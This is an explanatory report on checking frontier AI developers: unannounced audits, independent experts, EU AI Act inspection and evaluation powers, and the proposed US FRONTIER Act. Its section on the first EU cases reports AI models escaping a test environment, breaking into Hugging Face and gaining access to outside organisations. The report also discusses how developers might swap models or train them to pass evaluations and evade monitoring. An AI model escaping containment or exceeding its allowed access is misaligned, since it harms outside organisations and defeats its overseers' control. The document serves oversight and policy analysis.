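# Unannounced audits and independent technical experts in the oversight of AI developers

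## What is checked, who checks it, and why notice and independence matter

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and decide when employees and customers may use them. Many have published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Readers of a framework cannot tell whether staff follow it, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

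Governments and AI companies have begun to bring in outsiders to check the companies' work. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with the US president, under which each company is to work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The six have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The value of such checks depends partly on whether the company knows when the checker is coming and whether the checker is independent of the company. A surprise visit by a company's own consultant goes wrong in quite different ways from a scheduled visit by a stranger, though people often confuse notice with independence.

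### Audits, evaluations, inspections and spot checks

An audit is a structured check of whether a company's claims are true or whether it meets the rules that apply to it. Someone other than the people responsible carries it out, and it ends in a report. An evaluation is narrower. It tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Auditors may run evaluations or repeat the developer's, but a test score alone doesn't show whether the developer kept its promises. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, made this distinction about its own work in an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it wrote that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything".

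In an inspection, the checker looks at premises, systems or records directly instead of reading someone's account of them. An inspection is unannounced if the organisation does not know in advance when it will happen. A spot check is a short check of a sample of sites, records or systems, often chosen at random and often without warning. One exercise can combine these. For example, an auditor may inspect a data centre and spot-check its access records during the same visit.

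*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would keep the risks down. The distinction matters for reading any audit report because a developer can pass one review and fail the other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out, for instance, that Anthropic's commitment to roughly annual outside reviews covered procedure but not outcomes.

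### What there is to examine at an AI developer

An auditor usually starts by turning each promise in the developer's safety framework into something that can be checked. This is hard when a promise is loosely worded. A developer that says it "may" consult outside experts, for example, keeps its word whether or not it consults any. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that talk of "auditing" is somewhat premature because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This is a fair objection to audits of whether a model is safe, but it has less force against audits of whether staff did a particular thing on a particular date.

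For questions of that sort, the auditor checks the test records, which should show which tests staff ran, on which version of the model, when, and with what result. On security, the auditor checks who can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how the company would notice a theft. Incident logs record what has gone wrong and what staff did about it.

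Internal use of models is harder to see from outside. Employees may work with a model months before the public does, or with a version that has fewer restrictions. Most outside testing has taken place before release, through external interfaces. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out risks that depend on how developers use and govern models internally.

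The last object checked is the model itself, and evaluators can have three levels of access to it. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. Much of the other evidence is in documents or in what people know. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees.

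An auditor can be right about one of these objects and wrong about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error. The flagship product may be in good order while an internal tool with wider permissions is not, or engineers may swap a safety filter a week after the auditor leaves. The paper grades audits by how many such errors the auditor can rule out:

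| Level of assurance | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of one system; the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months | Internal documents, staff interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
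| High | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several separate audit teams, regular unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Regular unannounced inspections appear only at the top level, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026. They reason that cheaper audits mostly catch error and negligence, and that ruling out deceit requires a much more intrusive regime. Unannounced checks could still be useful at lower levels, since a spot check of ordinary records needs none of the exotic technology in the bottom row.

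### Who does the checking

Four kinds of checker can examine a developer, and the difference between them lies in who let them in.

A regulator's own staff have legal authority to enter a developer's premises. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills models this oversight on bank supervision. Officials read internal documents, interview employees at every level and observe meetings, and they can require changes or delay a launch based on what they learn. A bank regulator may even station an examiner permanently on the premises. Wills concedes that skilled officials are hard to recruit because developers pay far better than governments do, and that officials may come to defer to the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture.

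A regulator without the necessary skills can appoint an independent technical expert, a specialist from outside both the developer and the regulator's staff. The European Commission may do this under the EU AI Act. The expert acts under the regulator's authority and works on questions the regulator sets. Because the regulator chooses the expert, she has less reason to please the company, though she may hope to work for it one day.

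Auditors hired by the developer work under a contract with the company they examine, as in the White House accord. If the company both chooses and pays its auditor, known as a client-pays model, the auditor has a financial reason to keep the company happy. No existing profession is clearly suited to the job. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly on compliance work and on handling confidential information, but poorly on knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, in 2025, had no record of compliance reviews, so one suggestion is to pair the two kinds of firm.

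Evaluators can also gain access by voluntary agreement with a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access close to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Embedded evaluators like these may see more than an official would, but their access depends on the company's consent.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR, for example, could test a model for a regulator one month and at a developer's invitation the next. Even if it used the same people and methods, what it was free to examine and publish might differ.

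### Notice and independence as separate choices

An organisation has notice if it knows when the checker will look. The checker's independence depends on whether the organisation chooses her, pays her, or holds some other power over her. Notice and independence can each change without the other.

| | Checker depends on the organisation | Checker is independent of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Date known in advance** | A restaurant owner hires a hygiene consultant, who comes on an agreed day | A health regulator gives a doctors' surgery two weeks' notice |
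| **No warning** | A shop chain pays a mystery shopper to test its own branches | Government inspectors walk into a hospital emergency department on a Monday evening |

The examples in the right-hand column are real. England's health regulator, the CQC, usually tells surgeries before it inspects them so that the visit does not disrupt patients' care, as its *When we will inspect GP practices* explains. The Monday evening visit took place in South Wales, and the inspector told Herald.Wales that arriving unannounced let his team see a service as a patient sees it.

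If staff know an audit is coming, they can finish overdue work, tidy the files or, at worst, hide something. An unannounced audit gives them less chance to change the evidence. Independence affects what the auditor looks for and what she is willing to report. An independent auditor will report honestly on what she sees, but that may be only what staff have prepared for her, while an auditor who arrives unannounced may understate the problems she finds if she needs the company's business next year. Strengthening one safeguard therefore does little to make up for a lack of the other.

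The amount of notice also varies. The UK medicines regulator normally gives a drug plant at least a month's warning, but MHRA's *An Inspector Calls* (2017) explains that inspectors may also come at a few days' notice, or at none. The UK tax authority gives at least seven days' notice of an ordinary announced visit, and HMRC's *Information & Inspection Powers* treats anything less as short notice. Before it moved to unannounced visits, Britain's pharmacy regulator would give a six-week window for a visit but not the exact day, according to The Pharmacist. Resident examiners and embedded evaluators are permanently based in the building, so there is no date to announce.

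An AI developer can know when a test will take place without knowing what it will contain. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure test environments where the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Anyone with an ordinary account can also test a public model at any time without telling its developer, so the timing of an audit matters most for things that only an insider can see.

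### A worked example: testing before internal use

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that its safety team will run three tests on every new model before any employee uses it for work. On 2 March, some engineers who are behind on a project start using a new model to write code before anyone has run the tests. If nobody intervened, the safety team would finish the tests on 30 March, four weeks late.

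In the first case, the auditor gives six weeks' notice in a letter that arrives on 9 March, and she visits on 20 April. By then the safety team has run all three tests and filed the reports, and the relevant staff are ready to meet her. She can read everything, interview everyone, and repeat one of the tests to check the result. She can still discover the breach, but only if she asks when an employee first used the model and gets the date from the computer system rather than from a memo written last week. An auditor working at the limited level of assurance, who largely accepts the company's statements, would probably stop at the reports and conclude that all three tests had been done.

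An auditor who arrives on 9 March without advance notice has an easier job, because the model is on the list that employees can choose from and the test folder is still empty. But a single visit on a random day of the year would fall inside that four-week gap only about one time in thirteen, and four random visits would have roughly a 27% chance of catching it at least once. On any other day, she would still have to compare old dates, with less time and perhaps without the one engineer who understands the test system.

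An auditor with standing access to two logs, one of every request that employees send to a model and one of every completed test, can use a simple rule: raise an alarm when a model receives a request before its three tests are complete. The alarm would go off on 2 March, and it would also catch any other model used before its tests were complete, without a visit or luck. But she cannot see what the logs leave out, such as a model running on machines that nobody connected to the logging system, or entries that an administrator has deleted. Detecting these omissions requires accounting for all of the developer's computing power and making the logs tamper-evident, which is technically hard.

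So the value of surprise in this case depends on how easily staff could alter past records. Six weeks' notice does little harm to the audit if first-use dates are in a log that nobody can change, but if the only record is a folder of reports, notice may prevent the auditor from making the finding at all.

Even with full access, an auditor has to interpret what the promise meant. She must decide whether a researcher who tries out a half-trained version counts as an employee using the model, and whether a retrained version of last month's model is new. Even after an unannounced audit, an auditor whose contract is up for renewal may call a four-week breach a "sequencing issue", and the readers of her report will never see the log.

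### What surprise and outside experts cost

Most inspectors book ahead for a practical reason. HMRC tells its officers that booking is meant to ensure the right people and records are on the premises. A surprise visitor may find neither, and takes up the time of whoever is there. When Britain's pharmacies faced unannounced visits, their trade association worried about shops with a single pharmacist on duty. The Pharmacist's *Unannounced inspections will not give a true picture of a pharmacy's quality* went further and argued that inspectors do not see a normal day, because the pharmacist must divide her attention between them and her patients. That argument is weaker for a developer with hundreds of staff and computer-kept records, though it holds for interviews.

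Security is a more serious objection to unannounced audits at an AI company. A developer that admits strangers on demand weakens the security that an auditor should be examining. One way around this is to vet a pool of inspectors in advance and keep only the date secret.

The law also limits unannounced visits. Under HMRC's *How to do a compliance check*, tax officers may visit unannounced only where there is a clear operational need, at a reasonable hour and after a safety assessment. *Principles for carrying out early years inspection and regulatory work without notice* requires nursery inspectors to give a senior officer their reasons for visiting without notice and to record them, partly because such visits are likely to make staff and children anxious. A private auditor has no power of entry, so she can visit a developer unannounced only if the developer has agreed in advance to allow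 it.

Using outside experts is expensive and creates security risks, whether or not their visits are announced. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. Every outsider who holds a company's secrets is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses in its *Update on Security at METR*. Attackers stole a key to public models in March, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

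Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit their developers, and many of these experts own shares in a developer, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because a stricter rule might leave too few people to do the work.

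## Legal powers to inspect AI developers without notice

Officials need legal authority to enter an AI company unannounced. The EU's 2024 AI Act includes such a power, but it covers only some of a frontier developer's activities.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and the model is the component inside it that does most of the processing. Officials may visit the maker of a system without warning, but to examine a model they must first write to the developer, give reasons and set a deadline. Safety frameworks are mostly about models, so the power to visit without warning does not cover most of what an auditor of a frontier developer would want to see.

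### Surprise inspections of AI systems

In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities, which also take dangerous toys and chargers off the market, enforce the rules for most AI systems. Their powers come from a general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*. Article 14(4) includes the power to carry out "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products". Officials may also enter business premises to collect evidence, and they may acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.

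Article 74 of the AI Act applies these powers to AI systems and lets authorities inspect and acquire samples remotely. For instance, an official could test a chatbot under a false name so that the company could not give her a better-behaved version. However, she would see only what customers see.

Deeper checks give the company more warning, so the ones it cannot see coming are shallow. If a system is "high-risk", the Act's category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the authority is entitled to full access to its documentation and its training and testing data. The authority can get the source code only by making a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the rules and has exhausted its other checks or found them insufficient.

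Article 60 is one of the few parts of the Act that apply to a product before its release. It covers trials in which a company tests a high-risk system on real people. For example, a personnel department might use a recruitment tool for three months under a plan that the authority has approved. Member states must give their authorities the power to inspect such trials unannounced, remotely or on site.

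### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, widened Article 60 to more kinds of product. It also let member states permit similar trials in sectors such as aviation and road vehicles, under the same inspection rules.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In a bigger change, it now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude apps are systems of this kind. The 2024 text already gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems in general terms, and a new Article 75a specifies how it may use them. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial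 Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

Article 75a does not require the Office to warn a company before inspecting it. The Office must notify a company when it opens an investigation, but it may inspect before then. It must tell the national authority before an inspection, but it has to tell the company about the purpose, the possible fines and the right to go to court only "when conducting" the inspection.

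Once inside, officials may read and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs the officials, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. A company that refuses an inspection the Office has ordered faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal. The Office may also appoint independent technical experts and auditors to assist it.

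In countries where the law requires a judge's permission to enter a company's premises, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach, but may not ask for the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. The Office can apply to the judge without alerting the company, so this safeguard does little to reduce the element of surprise.

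However, the new power covers only premises in the EU, so inspectors could enter a developer's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco. They may examine data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", but it is unclear whether this includes data on an American server that staff can access from the Dublin office.

The rules inspectors can enforce are also narrow for now. The Omnibus postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. Until then, a surprise inspection of a frontier developer would mostly concern banned practices, such as manipulating users in harmful ways, or the labelling of AI-generated content. Neither has much to do with whether the company ran its tests for dangerous capabilities.

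### General-purpose models: a written request and a deadline

For the models themselves, the Commission follows a procedure set out in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act:

1. **Information request.** The Commission asks the developer for documents or other information. It states the legal basis and the purpose, sets a deadline, and warns of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in effect a series of formal conversations, before sending the request.
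2. **Decision to evaluate.** After consulting a board of member-state representatives, the AI Office may evaluate the model. If the question is whether the developer is complying with the Act, the Office may do this only where the answers to its information request were insufficient. If it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, it can skip the information request.
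3. **A second optional dialogue.** The Office may ask about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before it requests access.
4. **Request for access.** Under Article 92, the request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing.
5. **Measures and fines.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses access can be liable for a fine even if its model turns out to be perfectly safe.

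The developer therefore always has some warning, but how much depends on why the Commission wants access. If it is checking compliance, the company will already have answered at least one letter about the subject. In a systemic-risk evaluation, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel, the request for access could be the company's first notice.

No minimum deadline applies to that request. But under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations, time limits start on the next working day. This appears to rule out demanding immediate access. A developer can also ask for an extension, which the Commission may grant after considering whether it would harm the investigation.

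In the earlier example, the developer's engineers start using a new model on 2 March, four weeks before the safety team finishes testing it. If the Commission asked for the test records on 9 March with a three-week deadline, the company could finish the tests and submit a full set of reports on time. Like the auditor who gives six weeks' notice, the Commission would then depend on unaltered records of when the model was first used. For AI systems, Article 75a lets the AI Office order a company to preserve its data. The procedure for models does not expressly provide for such an order. This is arguably a worse gap than the lack of surprise visits, because an order to preserve data would make notice much less harmful.

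### What the Commission can see, and what it can hide

The procedure lacks surprise but partly makes up for it with the depth of access it allows. Article 2 of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it, and their access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The developer must make sure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. This access goes well beyond the black-box testing that outside evaluators have usually had to accept.

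The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could read the evaluators' questions in its logs and train the model to pass.

With the logs off, the company can't see individual questions or answers, but it still knows that an evaluation is happening and roughly when, because it received a request and set up the access. It also knows roughly what the evaluation is about, since the request must state its purpose and reasons and name the components that the Commission wants to see. If the Commission asks for a certain speed and capacity, the company can also guess at the scale of the tests.

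A dishonest developer could exploit this by supplying a more cautious version of the model during the access period. Evaluators with access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure have some ways to detect a swap, and they could use an ordinary account to compare the model's answers with those of the public version. They can't make that comparison for a model that only employees use.

Switching off logs also weakens security, because companies use logs to notice when someone is copying their models' weights. An evaluator with an employee's access and no logging would be an attractive target for a thief, who could use the evaluator's account without leaving the usual traces. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before it appoints them, and a developer could cite the words "to the extent necessary" to argue that some logs should stay on.

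### Where officials may enter and where they may not

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation gives the Commission a power to enter a model developer's premises. The developer must provide "internal access" and access to infrastructure on request. The Omnibus did not change this. Its list of amendments goes from Article 77 straight to Article 95 and does not include the article on fines for model developers.

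This is odd compared with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 69 lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines, bring outside experts, and demand explanations of algorithms and data handling. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision first, but it doesn't have to deliver it before the visit. EU officials can therefore inspect a large social network's offices unannounced to find out how it ranks posts, but they contact the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon in writing.

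| What officials want to examine | Who may do it | Entry without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Yes |
| AI systems built on the same company's model | AI Office | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office, for the Commission | No; a written request for access, with a deadline |
| Very large online platforms and search engines | European Commission | Yes, after a formal decision |

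A company can fall into more than one row. While inspecting a chatbot's maker under Article 75a, officials might find evidence about the underlying model. They could probably use it, because the article allows findings to be used only for "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation. They could hardly use a chatbot inspection as a pretext for investigating the model, because they must tell the company the subject of the inspection, and the company could challenge a pretext in court. Evidence from an inspection under the Digital Services Act is harder to reuse, because the Omnibus lets officials use information obtained under one law for the other only if the company agrees.

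### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then it relied on cooperation, including what Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues. Cooperation could be slow; The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

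Two incidents soon tested the new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarised a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

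According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and a Commission spokesperson's more guarded statement that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not give the Commission any search powers. It can already request access to a model before proceedings begin, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market.

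Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

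The lawyers' reading is the more natural one if the models had never been released. Their argument is much weaker if a developer was running further tests on a model already on sale, because the exclusion applies only before a model reaches the market. Under the Act, the exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission might try to rely on that, but an agent's accidental escape from a laboratory is not obviously a company testing a product in the real world.

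Whether an unreleased model legally counts as a general-purpose AI model affects inspections as well as fines. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, but if an unreleased model doesn't count as one, the Commission cannot demand access to it. A developer could then use its most capable model internally for months without any EU evaluator being able to inspect it. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines from 2025, which treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, well before release. No court has yet ruled on whether this interpretation is right.

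### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry send officials into an AI company's offices to examine books and documents if it suspects certain breaches. The officials must follow the country's general law on administrative investigations, which normally requires written notice seven days ahead. They can inspect without advance notice if they have some reason to think a warning might lead someone to destroy evidence.

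Chinese regulators may inspect generative AI services under interim measures from 2023. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate and to explain their training data and algorithms, and it does not set a notice period.

In the UK, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A different body, the data protection regulator, has been able since 2018 to demand immediate access to a company's premises without notice in urgent cases where it suspects a breach of data protection law. It could use this power against an AI company that mishandled personal data, but not to find out whether the company had tested a model for its ability to design weapons.

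American law on frontier AI has so far relied on disclosure. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. At the federal level, the voluntary White House accord gives officials no right of entry, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would work through government-licensed private bodies.

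Any American law that authorised surprise visits would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. But the Court accepted that inspectors could obtain one without telling the owner, and that a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect could justify it, even with no evidence against that business. Random spot checks of AI developers could probably meet that standard.

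### The case for continuous supervision

Under any law that allows surprise visits, officials have to choose a place and a day, and they may choose badly. Wills instead proposes supervision modelled on that of banks. A law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would begin with regular reports and ask for more if something worried them. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practice between companies. If they later found serious risks, they could go as far as revoking a licence.

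Supervision is attractive because officials can ask questions at any time. They would learn about a new model while employees were still trying it out, and they could follow up on an odd answer the same afternoon. It is much harder for a company to prepare for officials who may ask about anything than to tidy the documents that an annual inspection covers. Supervision also suits a field in which nobody knows what the rules should be, since officials can gather information now and write the rules later.

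The main objection is to this same freedom. Wills acknowledges that officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily or delay useful products, and that companies may not know how to comply. The officials' remit may also grow until they neglect the most serious risks. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of discretion, and supervision could work.

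Wills believes that frontier AI passes this test. The first condition is the hardest to show, because the alternatives have barely been tried. The EU has had enforceable powers over model developers for only four months and hasn't yet completed a case. The argument for supervision will weaken if written requests produce honest and timely answers, but it will become much stronger if the Commission spends a year establishing what happened in two incidents that the companies themselves disclosed.

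Cost is a smaller objection than it seems. A permanent team at each developer would be expensive, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and governments commonly charge banks fees to cover their supervision. The EU already lets the AI Office recover its full costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. Governments would have more trouble finding enough capable officials than paying for them.

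Due process is harder to protect. Before the Commission can fine a model developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and give it access to the file. A bank-style supervisor might instead suggest in a meeting that the company delay a launch. The company would then have no formal decision to appeal, and may not want to challenge a supervisor whose goodwill it will need later.

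A legislature could limit this problem by letting supervisors read documents and question staff at any time, but requiring written reasons and a right of appeal for any instruction to delay or change a model, with a fast track for emergencies. Officials would lose some of their informal influence over companies, which Wills counts among the strengths of supervision. But they would keep their continuous access, which reveals more about what a developer is doing than occasional surprise visits do.

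## How auditors of AI developers are chosen, paid and kept independent

Officials who are allowed to read any document at an AI company still need experts to interpret it, and few governments employ enough of them. Most plans for overseeing frontier developers therefore rely on outside specialists. How much these specialists can be trusted depends on who selects and pays them, which ties disqualify them, who receives their reports and who can remove them.

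In the EU, the European Commission chooses any outside expert it uses to evaluate a general-purpose AI model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, developers would choose their own auditors, but the largest would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor.

### Experts who work for the European Commission

Under Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations, the Commission normally chooses experts through a public call for expressions of interest with published selection criteria. It can turn the applicants into a standing list and later appoint people from it without another competition. It can also buy an evaluation through ordinary EU procurement, which probably suits a firm with staff and equipment better than a professor working alone.

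The quickest method is to appoint a member of the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises the AI Office, because this requires no call. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. All 60 seats are now full. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. That leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Americans and Britons, although many of the most experienced evaluators work in the US and the UK.

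A panel member may not work for any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. She must declare her interests, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declaration. The Commission can dismiss her if she breaks these rules.

Before the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must also consider whether she shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must look at any contracts she has had with the model's developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with other providers matter because an expert who earns her living from one developer might be too harsh on its competitor. The Commission also considers her earlier evaluations for it, presumably because an expert who relies on the Commission for work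 may tell it what it wants to hear.

None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, since the Commission only has to "take into account" what it finds. It may soon have to use this discretion, because seven of the names on *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, also appear on the Commission's list of panel members. They include Miles Brundage, Michael Chen and Charlotte Stix. The paper gives Chen's affiliation as METR and Stix's as Apollo Research.

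METR has a team inside Anthropic, by agreement with the company. If the Commission wanted a METR researcher to evaluate one of Anthropic's models, it would have to decide whether METR's agreement counts as the researcher's own contract with Anthropic. A strict reading would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, but a lenient one would let researchers evaluate a developer whose goodwill their employer needs to keep its access.

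A majority of the panel's members can also send the AI Office an alert about a model, which may lead to an evaluation. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. A member could vote for an alert and then carry out the evaluation that follows. The panel's rules address only the reverse problem. If an appointment as an evaluator would make a member less impartial in her panel work, a colleague takes over that work.

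A developer that objects to the Commission's choice of expert can submit "reasoned observations", but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that she does not meet the criteria. A lower bar would let a company reject any expert it feared. The Commission may also dismiss an expert if her circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on her independence, or if she fails to protect confidential information.

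Neither article specifies who pays the expert. The Commission would pay under a procurement contract, and it also pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests. The developer has no say over the fee in either case.

The largest gap is that Articles 3 and 4 require an expert to stay independent throughout her appointment but do not stop her from joining the developer the week after it ends. The same regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the Commission's file. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both he and the developer must tell the Commission the terms of the job. It is hard to see why the Commission's own evaluators, who may have had access to a model's weights, should have no similar duty.

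### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission will probably carry out few evaluations itself, so most outside testing in the EU will depend on the developers. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise that independent external evaluators will test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests.

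The developer finds and appoints these evaluators. It may go without them if the model is no riskier than one that has already been fully assessed, or if it searched early and found no one suitable.

The second exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators are few. However, a developer can create a shortage by offering bad terms. An evaluator who wants two months and the right to publish may turn down a contract that offers ten days and no publication, and the developer could then report that its search had failed. Anyone checking whether a developer has kept this promise should therefore ask to see the offers it made.

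### The FRONTIER Act and its annual compliance audit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

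House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of an updated version. The full text was still to come, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, so the details of the July version may change.

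That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives bigger developers more duties. A developer is "large" if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but would not need a licence.

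A developer could not hire an auditing firm if either had a financial interest in the other, such as shares or another investment. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the results.

These rules would prevent the most obvious ways of buying a good report, but would do little about the most common temptation, which is to please the developer in the hope of winning the contract again next year. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also does not require a cooling-off period for an auditor who used to work for the developer, and its sections on audits do not limit a developer's freedom to replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

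The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and explain how the firm managed those conflicts.

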